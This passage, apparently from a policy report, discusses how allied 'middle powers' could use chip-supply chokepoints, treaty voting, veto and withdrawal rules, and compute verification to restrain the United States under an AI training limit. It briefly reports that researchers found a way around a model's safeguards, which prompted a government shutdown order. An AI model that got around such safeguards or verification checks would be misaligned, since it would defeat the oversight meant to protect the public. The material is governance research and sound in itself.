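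The rule can forbid sales but not compel them, so Washington could not use it to make ASML ship a machine to Arizona or make TSMC accept an order from Nvidia. Washington could use it to retaliate against a supply cut, for instance by forbidding ASML to serve its other customers. It could also use ordinary export controls to keep Cymer's light sources in California. Either step would hurt American chip supply as well, but Dylan judges that a Dutch cut-off would mean "mutually assured destruction at best", even before Washington used its leverage in finance or defence.

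### Allies and export controls since the Cold War

From 1950 to 1994, the Western allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, in Paris. By the end its 17 members included most of NATO, along with Japan and Australia. COCOM had no founding treaty. Members had to agree unanimously to put an item on the list of restricted goods, and any member could block another's request to sell a listed item to a communist country. Each government policed its own companies.

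Consensus gave small members a say over what the group restricted, but the United States could still add restrictions of its own. It did so after Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981. President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences.

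The European governments refused to comply. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texan company, to deliver its compressors, and Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several companies from obeying the American order. West Germany and Italy also backed their companies' contracts. Washington cut off supplies of American goods to the companies that shipped, but in November 1982 it withdrew the sanctions in return for little more than joint studies of trade with the Soviet bloc. France denied agreeing even to the studies, and the pipeline went ahead.

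Four decades later, the Dutch government mostly gave way. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of its own chipmaking equipment to China and pressed its allies to do the same. It wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which are a generation older than EUV but can still make fairly advanced chips. The two governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and the Dutch imposed controls that June.

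In September, however, the Dutch issued licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales of these machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. American officials complained, and the Dutch revoked licences for some of the most advanced machines. By then Washington had also claimed jurisdiction over older models that contained any American parts. The Dutch regained the licensing of those machines by adopting matching controls in September 2024.

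Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials. The Americans said they could have imposed the foreign direct product rule at any point. They said they had waited mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, though some had also worried that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products. None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. Some evidence does suggest that the Dutch had leverage. An American official had publicly called the restrictions on US companies a "down payment" to win allies over, and ASML gained a year of profitable sales, though the two governments had settled the timetable in advance.

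Officials may be reluctant to admit that a small ally deterred them, and the Dutch never threatened to withhold anything. Even so, the interviews suggest that Washington was restrained mainly by its own view of what allies were worth, which a later president might not share.

The Europeans had several advantages in 1982 that the Dutch lacked. Four large governments acted at once, each had jobs and gas supplies at stake, and their companies already had the contracts and much of the equipment, whereas ASML needs a continuing supply of American parts. In both cases, though, the allies were deciding whether to join an American restriction on a third country. An oversight coalition would have to restrict the United States itself, which the allies did not do in either case.

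### Chip sales to China

Washington's own controls show how hard it is to sustain a supply cut. In early 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited chip exports by country. The rule was partly meant to give Washington leverage in deals with individual governments (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025, *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*). The Trump administration scrapped it that May. That year it also began requiring licences for sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a less powerful AI chip, and then reversed the decision, according to Brookings. It later cleared the stronger H200 for a limited number of Chinese companies, Al Jazeera reported, before it tightened the controls again in November 2026.

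Money explains at least some of this. The Chinese market was "massively lucrative" for Nvidia, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026), so every restriction cost an influential American company sales. If Taiwan and South Korea cut off the United States, their governments would come under similar pressure to resume supply, probably much sooner, because TSMC and SK Hynix rely heavily on American customers.

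Smuggling weakens the controls further. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. He said that Nvidia had complied with the rules, and a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, Newsweek reported. The testimony does not show how many chips have reached China. For a coalition trying to restrict the United States, smuggling would probably matter less than remote access, because American developers could rent chips in a neutral country without moving any hardware.

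### The Fable shutdown

In June 2026 the United States cut off its allies from two American AI models that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. On the evening of 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

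Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order had not told it to cut off Americans. Anthropic's older models stayed available. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and had used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also said, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter had given no specific details of the security concern.

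The allies had no exemption. Britain asked for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to an unnamed source in The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The European Union had to negotiate with the White House because Anthropic could not restore access on its own. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron of France led talks at the G7 summit that week on giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models.

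The allies mostly talked about depending less on American AI. According to Bergen and Nussbaum's *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*, France announced that its civil service would use a tool from the French developer Mistral. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said that countries would be doing something wrong if they did not diversify. He had already proposed that middle powers share computing resources and use their supply-chain companies as leverage. No ally appears to have threatened to withhold chips or machines during the shutdown.

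The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government more early access to models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. Allied complaints may have helped, but so may American ones. DW reported that more than 170 technology executives had signed a letter against the order, and Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers worldwide. That dependence gives the allies leverage as buyers. Buying more American AI would increase their leverage, but also their exposure to another shutdown.

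The shutdown took effect the same evening, whereas a halt to Taiwanese fabrication would take about four months to reduce deliveries. Washington can also hinder verification by withdrawing the access that other members need to test American models themselves, and restoring that access may take longer than lifting the order. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

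### The debate over middle-power leverage

Supporters of chokepoint strategies think middle powers should acquire leverage now because they may need it badly later. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes four possible futures that differ in how fast frontier AI advances and how far the best models lead cheap alternatives. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has the means and the motive to ration its best systems. A country that makes something Americans need would be harder to cut off. Winter-Levy concludes that such leverage is useful in almost every future and most useful in those most dangerous for middle powers.

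Forethought, a research group, has a more detailed plan. The group believes the United States needs its allies to beat China, so they should trade that help, including their chips, for guaranteed access to American AI, and be willing to sell to China if Washington refuses. As a later safeguard, Forethought suggests "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal. If that failed, the allies should insist that any American superintelligence be built to refuse to crush other countries. Forethought warns against waiting because the allies' leverage will shrink as the American lead grows.

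Both proposals are mainly about access to American AI. Access is easier to win than a limit on training, because AI companies want foreign customers and would lobby on the allies' side. A training limit would cost them money, so they would probably lobby against it. Governments might also have to choose between the two demands. A country that used its leverage to get access to the next model would have less left for delaying that model, and less reason to want the delay.

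Threatening to turn to China would suit an oversight coalition especially badly. The threat might frighten Washington more than any tariff, but carrying it out would send chips and equipment to the only other state with near-frontier developers, speeding up the race the coalition wanted to slow. Kill switches, unlike a supply cut, would work on chips already installed. But an American government willing to let foreigners destroy its data centres would probably accept a training limit too.

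Dylan concludes from the Dutch case that a middle power has leverage only if three conditions hold: the leading power cannot easily replace what the middle power supplies, losing that supply would hurt the leading power more than the middle power, and the middle power can withstand retaliation for long enough to matter. The Netherlands clearly meets the first condition. It probably fails the other two on its own, because ASML is so important to the Dutch economy and depends on American parts.

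Pooling chokepoints could help coalition members withstand retaliation. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj accepts that ASML alone gave the Dutch almost no leverage but argues that nobody has tried a real coalition. Such a coalition could combine Dutch lithography, Korean memory and Japanese equipment with Canadian and Norwegian energy. The technical case is sound, because advanced chips need nearly all of these suppliers, as War on the Rocks points out. But any one of them could therefore interrupt production alone, so pooling adds little to the harm that a cut-off would do. Pooling is useful because it spreads the retaliation across members, which works only if Washington cannot defeat them one at a time, a danger guywj acknowledges.

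Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, objects to the whole approach because when governments collect chokepoints to make themselves safer, others feel threatened and do the same, which can leave all of them less secure. His example is a bill in Congress that would stop ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron from selling DUV machines to China. China might retaliate by withholding rare-earth metals. Brookings also advises middle powers against using their supply positions to apply pressure, which would invite a confrontation. The Tony Blair Institute takes a middle position, recommending that governments hold such leverage within allied coalitions and keep it as a deterrent instead of using it routinely.

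An oversight coalition can deter a breach only if the other side knows the penalty, but announcing it gives that side a reason to prepare. If the members say they will stop supplying chips after a breach, Washington has a reason to pay for replacement factories beforehand, and the penalty gets weaker each year. Announcing a cutoff of lithography or fabrication is less risky, because even a determined American effort would probably need several years to replace them. Memory is a worse choice for a public threat because Micron already makes it and could expand.

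## Writing votes, vetoes and exit clauses that reach the strongest member

Partners can threaten to cut off supplies after a breach only if they have agreed what counts as a breach and who decides whether one has happened. Negotiators usually write such rules with a weaker offender in mind, and the rules tend to fail against a stronger one. The limit may not cover the strongest member. If it does, that member may be able to outvote the others, block the finding against it, or leave before any penalty takes effect.

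### Whom the rules bind

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, namely the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member may not have nuclear weapons and must place all its nuclear material under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. The five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but have no deadline, and the IAEA does not inspect their arsenals.

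West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries complained that inspections would burden their civil nuclear industries but not their American competitors. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civil plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency too. The resulting agreement, which took effect in 1980, excludes anything of direct national security significance and lets the United States remove plants from the list of those open to inspection. The other four recognized nuclear-weapon states made similar voluntary offers. The weaker states therefore got a somewhat fairer commercial deal, but no control over American weapons.

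An AI treaty could copy the exemption in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) by exempting any country whose companies had trained a model above the limit before a certain date. That would exempt the United States and China and bind about 190 countries that could not have broken the limit anyway. The NPT could work with its exemption because its main purpose was to stop more countries from getting the bomb. A training limit is meant to restrain the countries leading in AI, so the same exemption would defeat its purpose.

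Negotiators also have to decide whose ratification brings the treaty into force. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China. Neither has ratified it, so it has never taken effect. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a treaty that would take effect 60 days after any two states ratified it, even if neither had a frontier developer. Requiring ratification by only the United States and China by name would be safer. This would let either of them block the treaty, but they can do that already, because a limit without them would restrain almost nobody.

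### Who votes

If each country had one vote, eleven partners could always outvote the United States, which gives it a good reason to refuse. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a compromise reached in 1964 by the founders of Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Members voted in proportion to their expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, and a cap on newcomers' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5%.

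Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of other members with 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so Washington could eventually proceed on those decisions without European support, though it always needed support from some other members.

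A permanent agreement replaced these terms in 1973. It capped the American share at 40%, however much Americans used the system, and moved management from an American company, Comsat, to Intelsat itself. It also let a decision pass if all but three governors supported it, regardless of their voting shares, so the United States could no longer block one alone.

Washington accepted this for several reasons. In 1964 it had wanted a quick agreement on favourable terms, and to get one it had to promise its partners that the terms would be renegotiated. It also wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, which an openly American system would have undermined. It needed other countries' consent because they had to build the ground stations or let Americans build them. And the American armed forces had their own satellites, so the United States could do without the control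 it was giving up.

Few people in Washington would say the same about control of frontier AI. But Forethought notes that the United States depends on its allies more for advanced AI than it did for satellites. The timing of the Intelsat deal also seems worth copying. If an American government ever wants an AI agreement quickly, its partners could accept terms that favor the United States for the first few years and write a date for renegotiation into the text.

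The table shows how much of the other members' vote would be needed, under Intelsat's voting shares, to find the United States in breach of an arms limit, assuming the United States always votes against the finding. The case is hypothetical, because Intelsat's members were running a joint business and did not have to vote on such breaches.

| American share of votes | Simple majority | Two-thirds majority | Two-thirds majority, accused cannot vote |
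|---|---|---|---|
| 60.1% (Intelsat, 1964) | Impossible | Impossible | 67% |
| 40% (Intelsat, 1973) | More than 83% | Impossible | 67% |
| One vote of 12 | 7 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

If the partners used all their bargaining power to cut the American share of the vote from 60% to 40%, they would still hold only 60%, less than the two-thirds needed for a finding against the United States. They would do better to exclude any accused member from the vote on its own case and leave the United States with a large share on ordinary business.

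Equal votes don't remove the strongest member's influence either. Each member state of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has one vote. In 2002 its first head, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, was trying to bring Iraq into the organisation. Membership would have brought inspectors to Iraq while the Bush administration was making its case against Saddam Hussein. The United States accused Bustani of mismanagement, threatened to withhold its dues, about a fifth of the budget, and called a special conference to dismiss him.

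The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. Because abstentions did not count, fewer than half of the states present were enough for a two-thirds majority. An international labour tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but by then he had been out of office for over a year. An AI inspectorate could protect its head by counting abstentions as votes against dismissal and by having a tribunal hear the charges before the vote. It would also need enough reserves to operate for a year without American dues.

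### Who declares a breach

The IAEA separates the finding of a breach from the penalty. Its director general takes evidence of non-compliance to a board of 35 governments, where most decisions need only a majority and no member has a veto. The board reports a breach to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions that bind every country. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. In June 2011 the board voted 17 to 6 to report Syria. Russia and China, which can both veto Council resolutions, had voted against the report, and the Council took no action.

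The United States and China can each veto Security Council action against themselves, whereas Syria needed an ally to do so. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but governments have rarely applied that rule, and it does not cover sanctions or force. If an AI agency copied the IAEA, its board could still find the United States in breach, but the finding would need to have an effect without Council action. For instance, it could trigger penalties that each member had promised in advance to impose under its own law.

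Courts face the same veto. In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States in the International Court of Justice for arming the contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. Three days earlier, the United States had announced that it would not accept the court's jurisdiction in Central American disputes for two years. The judges held that this came too late, because the United States had promised to give six months' notice of any change. The United States then withdrew from the case, and in October 1985 it ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

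In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed reparations. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance. Eleven members voted in favour and three abstained, but the United States vetoed the resolution. The General Assembly then passed a similar but non-binding resolution. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991, after a government friendlier to Washington took office. As its drafters intended, the notice period kept the United States from escaping judgment at the last minute, but no one could enforce the judgment.

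A strong member can also decide on its own that someone else has broken the rules. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a last chance to disarm and sent inspectors back. The following March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain could not get the Council to authorise war, so they dropped their draft resolution and invaded that month, arguing that earlier resolutions gave them the authority. American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

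The Council could not stop the invasion, and it never penalised the invaders. It probably made the war more expensive for them, because several governments that might have sent troops or money wanted a UN mandate first. The worry for an AI coalition is that Washington would accuse China of a secret training run, reject the inspectors' denial, and use the accusation to justify exceeding the limit itself. A treaty could at least bar members from suspending their duties over another's breach until the inspectorate has reported.

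Strong members have a legitimate fear of false charges. In 2022 Russia used the Biological Weapons Convention's complaint procedure to accuse the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. In the Security Council, only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained, so the proposal would have failed even if no member had a veto. This is a modest argument for trusting a majority, though an American official might reply that the next majority could be less friendly.

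### Who can veto

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. He told the commission that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." *The Baruch Plan* (1946) called for swift punishment of violators and would have stopped the great powers from vetoing that punishment.

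The veto ban applied to both sides equally, but the Soviet Union would have lost far more from it. Moscow already believed that the Americans had an unfair advantage in the Security Council, as *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains, and the veto was its main protection there. The order of the steps also favoured Washington. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this as a hidden American veto, because Washington could have abandoned the process partway through after giving up very little.

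Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months and punish violations under their own laws, and the veto would stay. The commission adopted Baruch's version that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan then stalled in the Security Council.

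A compromise on the veto would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspections could have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. Many American officials also wanted to keep their nuclear monopoly, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable.

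Zaidi and Dafoe also think that the veto Baruch fought over probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war. They seem right about punishment, since a vote to punish the United States means little if the voters would not carry it out. But vetoes over inspections and findings matter more, because an inspection requires little of the other members and could give each of them grounds to act.

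Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a short-notice challenge inspection of another. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision, so the accused needs overwhelming support from other members to keep inspectors out. The World Trade Organization used a similar rule to adopt its judges' decisions until the United States blocked appointments to its appeals court.

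The reversed vote has barely been tested against strong members. Nobody requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, and the American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse one on national security grounds. Even so, the reversed vote means an accused government can only refuse in public. Washington could quietly withhold its agreement under a consensus rule, but under the reversed rule it would have to turn inspectors away, which the other members could treat as a breach in itself.

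Giving every member a veto does not necessarily protect the weaker ones. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates its members' nuclear exports, decides by consensus. From 1992 it required countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material before they could buy reactors or fuel. India had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and had tested nuclear weapons, but the Bush administration wanted it as a partner and in 2008 asked the group to exempt it. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand objected. Any of them could have blocked the exemption, but American officials pressed their governments hard, and they gave way after India restated its voluntary halt to testing. China later built two more reactors for Pakistan, which is also outside the NPT, and said an older contract covered them.

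A small state that must veto alone becomes the obvious target for pressure. Requiring a three-quarters majority in a secret ballot for an exemption might have protected the objectors better than the veto did, although the United States might then have won the vote.

### How a member leaves

Most arms control treaties let a member withdraw if the member itself decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. In December 2001 President George W. Bush used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972, and the treaty ended six months later. Russia called the decision a mistake and renounced START II, a nuclear arms treaty that had not yet taken effect. The United States has also left the Paris climate agreement twice, giving a year's notice each time.

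North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and conducted a nuclear test in 2006, after which the Security Council imposed sanctions. The two countries' withdrawal clauses were similar, but only the other country had a Security Council veto.

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, one member's notice of withdrawal ended the treaty for all members two years later. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Under this rule, a member that leaves never has a period when only its rivals are bound. In an AI coalition, the rule would also turn one departure into a general race, so the other members should be free to decide whether to keep their limits.

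In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes a five-year agreement that members could leave with four months' notice. During the five years, a new organisation would work out when it was safe to relax the limits. If the members could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which an outsider suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to stay ahead.

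Four months' notice looks too short if the United States leaves. A halt to Taiwanese chip fabrication would take about four months to reduce deliveries, so even if Taiwan acted on the first day, the notice period would end just as the penalty began to work. A year's notice would give the partners about eight months of reduced deliveries before an American company could legally start the forbidden run. But Washington could spend that year building data centres and stockpiling memory, so the limit on new capacity should tighten once a member gives notice.

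Leaving out the exit clause would not help much. International law generally does not allow withdrawal from a treaty that lacks one, unless the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. But that rule would be unlikely to stop a president who had decided to exceed the limit. Finke warns that governments are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little freedom. Open withdrawal with a year's warning is better for the other members than a secret breach.

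### The AI drafts with a great power as the accused

The most complete draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. The United States and China would govern the agreement by consensus through an executive council. Other countries could join but would have no vote unless those two admitted them to the council.

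The two vetoes work differently at different stages. A training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. China could therefore stop an American run in this range by refusing to sign, without having to prove wrongdoing. Requiring consensus makes the limit stricter at this stage, because a run cannot start without it.

The consensus rule has the opposite effect when a member is accused of a violation, because the accused can block action against it. Suppose China suspects a secret American training run above the limit. The United States has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and another few days to explain. If China is still dissatisfied, it can request a challenge inspection, but both the inspection and any finding of violation need the council's consensus, so the United States can block either. China would have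 the same protection if the United States accused it. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out its voting rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

Under the draft, any member with credible evidence may take "Protective Actions", which can go as far as cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, and the others promise not to retaliate. Except in emergencies, it should first try milder measures such as sanctions. The accusing member would not have to prove intent, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence.

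Scher and colleagues argue that spelling this out strengthens deterrence. It might do so against a small country, but it is hard to believe that an American president would accept a Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas as lawful under a treaty, especially when the council had made no finding. Partners such as Japan or the Netherlands would have to choose sides without an agreed account of the facts.

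Barring the accused from voting would not fix a council of two, because the accuser would then decide the case alone. The council needs members who are neither accuser nor accused. With five more countries on it, six would remain after the accused stepped aside, and the accuser would need three others to reach a two-thirds majority. Scher and colleagues suggest that the council could expand to include states with particular leverage over AI. The countries that make lithography machines and memory chips would be natural candidates, since they would also have to impose the penalty.

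The draft's exit clause goes further than that of any existing treaty. A departing member must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving. The MIRI Technical Governance Team defends this approach by citing North Korea, which suffered heavy sanctions, and Iran, whose nuclear programme foreign governments repeatedly sabotaged, but both are much weaker than the countries that opposed them. A US government that left in order to race would be very unlikely to dismantle its own data centres first.

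An international AI agency would probably follow the IAEA's procedure. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" in 2023, and the UN Secretary-General soon supported the idea. A majority of an IAEA-style board could find the United States or China in breach, which is more than the MIRI draft allows, but either country could then veto UN sanctions. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect several overlapping bodies instead of one agency. They acknowledge that governments could then choose the forum they liked best. An accused great power would benefit most, because it could ask a second body for a new review after a damaging finding by the first.

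Members of an Intelsat-style project would build advanced AI jointly, so they could exercise control before a training run rather than accuse one another afterwards. If a large run required the American votes plus another 12.5%, the allies could block it. This veto would cover only the joint project. American companies could train the same model separately unless the agreement also forbade that, and members would then again need a way to detect and punish breaches. Forethought leaves enforcement and voting shares for later work. China would presumably not be a member, so the project could deny it technology but could not accuse it of breaking the agreement.

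Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation, share chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that such a group could not verify what happens in the countries it excludes, and that those countries would have had no part in writing the rules. Misconduct by the group's own leader, the United States, would be an even more awkward problem. The partners could respond to Chinese misconduct by withholding chips, but they could not easily do the same to the United States, because most of those chips are American designs. Ryan notes that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention and walked away from a decade of negotiations, which then collapsed.

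### Unequal rules as the price of joining

Supporters of unequal rules start from the fact that nobody can make the United States sign. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues that it would be foolish for Washington to accept any binding limit on its AI industry, because rivals would cheat and use the time to catch up. A government that partly accepts this argument will join only if it keeps some control over what happens next. The Security Council has a veto because the great powers would not have joined without one. The NPT's unequal terms also achieved a good deal. Almost every country accepted them, and far fewer have built nuclear weapons than many people feared in the 1960s.

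Opponents reply that the privileges defeat the agreement's purpose. The eleven partners would accept inspections and costs while the country with the most dangerous models judged itself. They might also be worse off than with no treaty, since they would have given up some of their freedom to respond and endorsed American conduct. The NPT's non-nuclear members have made a similar complaint for decades, because they kept a promise that is hard to withdraw while the disarmament they expected in return remains incomplete.

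The reply is strongest against an exemption from the limit and a veto over the finding. Either would let the United States exceed the limit without the coalition being able to say so officially. Other privileges do much less harm. The United States could have a large share of the vote on budgets and technical standards, a guaranteed board seat, strict protection for its companies' secrets, and a right to leave with a year's notice. It could even keep its veto over collective penalties, provided each member remained free to impose its own after a finding.

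An American government might still refuse these terms. The partners would then have to decide whether a weaker agreement was worth signing. Following Intelsat's example, they could ask for a date on which the privileges end. Intelsat's members could wait nine years for fairer rules, but if frontier AI advances as fast as many in Washington expect, a five-year privilege might cover the only period in which the limit mattered.

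## Detecting a breach in the strongest member's data centres

Even if coalition members vote fairly on whether the United States has broken a training limit, they need evidence of what American data centres have been doing. The closest working model for gathering it is nuclear safeguards, the checks the IAEA uses to confirm that countries are not diverting civil nuclear material into weapons.

### How nuclear safeguards work

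A country under full safeguards declares its nuclear material and the design of the plants that handle it. Each plant keeps accounts of its material. Inspectors take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they find at the next stocktaking. They also seal containers and install cameras so that they don't have to measure everything again on each visit.

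The agency measures missing material against a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month if the material could go almost straight into a weapon, three months if it is still in spent fuel, and a year if it would need further enrichment. These deadlines roughly follow the time a country would need to turn each material into a bomb.

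Accounting gets harder as plants get bigger. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% error in measuring that flow is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the agency has to watch the plant continuously as well as check its accounts.

Inspectors also cannot detect undeclared material from accounts. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited. The IAEA then began environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and laboratories analyse the dust. In 2003, samples from Iran contained particles of undeclared highly enriched uranium. Iran blamed contaminated parts bought abroad, and the agency needed about two years to confirm that this explained most of the particles.

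AI has no good equivalent of the dust that nuclear inspectors test for traces of enriched uranium. A cluster that finished a forbidden training run last month may look exactly like one that was used all month to answer customers' questions. Inspectors therefore have to be watching at the time, or have records that the operator could not have changed.

### A significant quantity of compute

The key quantity for a training limit is the amount of computing that would break it, and published drafts differ on this by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, while two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare in *How to Catch a GPU* would allow runs of up to 10²⁷.

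An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second when training at 40% of its peak speed. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes 1,000 of these chips about a month, and a run of 10²⁷ takes 100,000 of them more than nine months. Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to notice a fairly small cluster within weeks, whereas those enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ would have most of a year to find an enormous one.

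The problem at Rokkasho is worse here. If inspectors can account for 99% of the computing in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the missing 1% is enough for a run of 10²⁴ operations every month. The United States may host about three quarters of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips. A 1% error across the US share would be about 150,000 chips, which could together complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in a little over six months. Those chips would be scattered over many sites, so the real danger is smaller than if they were all in one place. But the same percentage error still matters far more in the strongest member than in a country with 20,000 chips.

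### Measures for checking compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms for governing compute by how close they are to use. The ones that treaties need most, such as counters built into chips, were among the least mature. The table draws mainly on those ratings.

| Measure | What it shows | Readiness in late 2026 | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
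| Chip registers | How many chips exist and who bought them | Trade data usable now; a full register needs more engineering | Chipmakers and their governments; Nvidia for customers' names |
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Ready | Nobody |
| Power records | Which sites draw a large, steady load | Ready for rough estimates | Utilities or the host government |
| On-site inspection | What is inside a declared site | Ready | The host government and the operator |
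| Workload classification | Whether a cluster is probably training a model | Works with cooperative operators | The operator |
| Replaying training records | Whether a declared run is the real one | Small pilots | The developer |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Software version close to use | The chip's designer and owner |
| On-chip counters and off-switches | How much a chip has computed; can also stop it | Years of development | Chip designers and the governments hosting the chips |
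| Protected whistleblowers | What employees know | Usable now, with patchy protection | The host country's legislature |

### Counting chips and finding data centres

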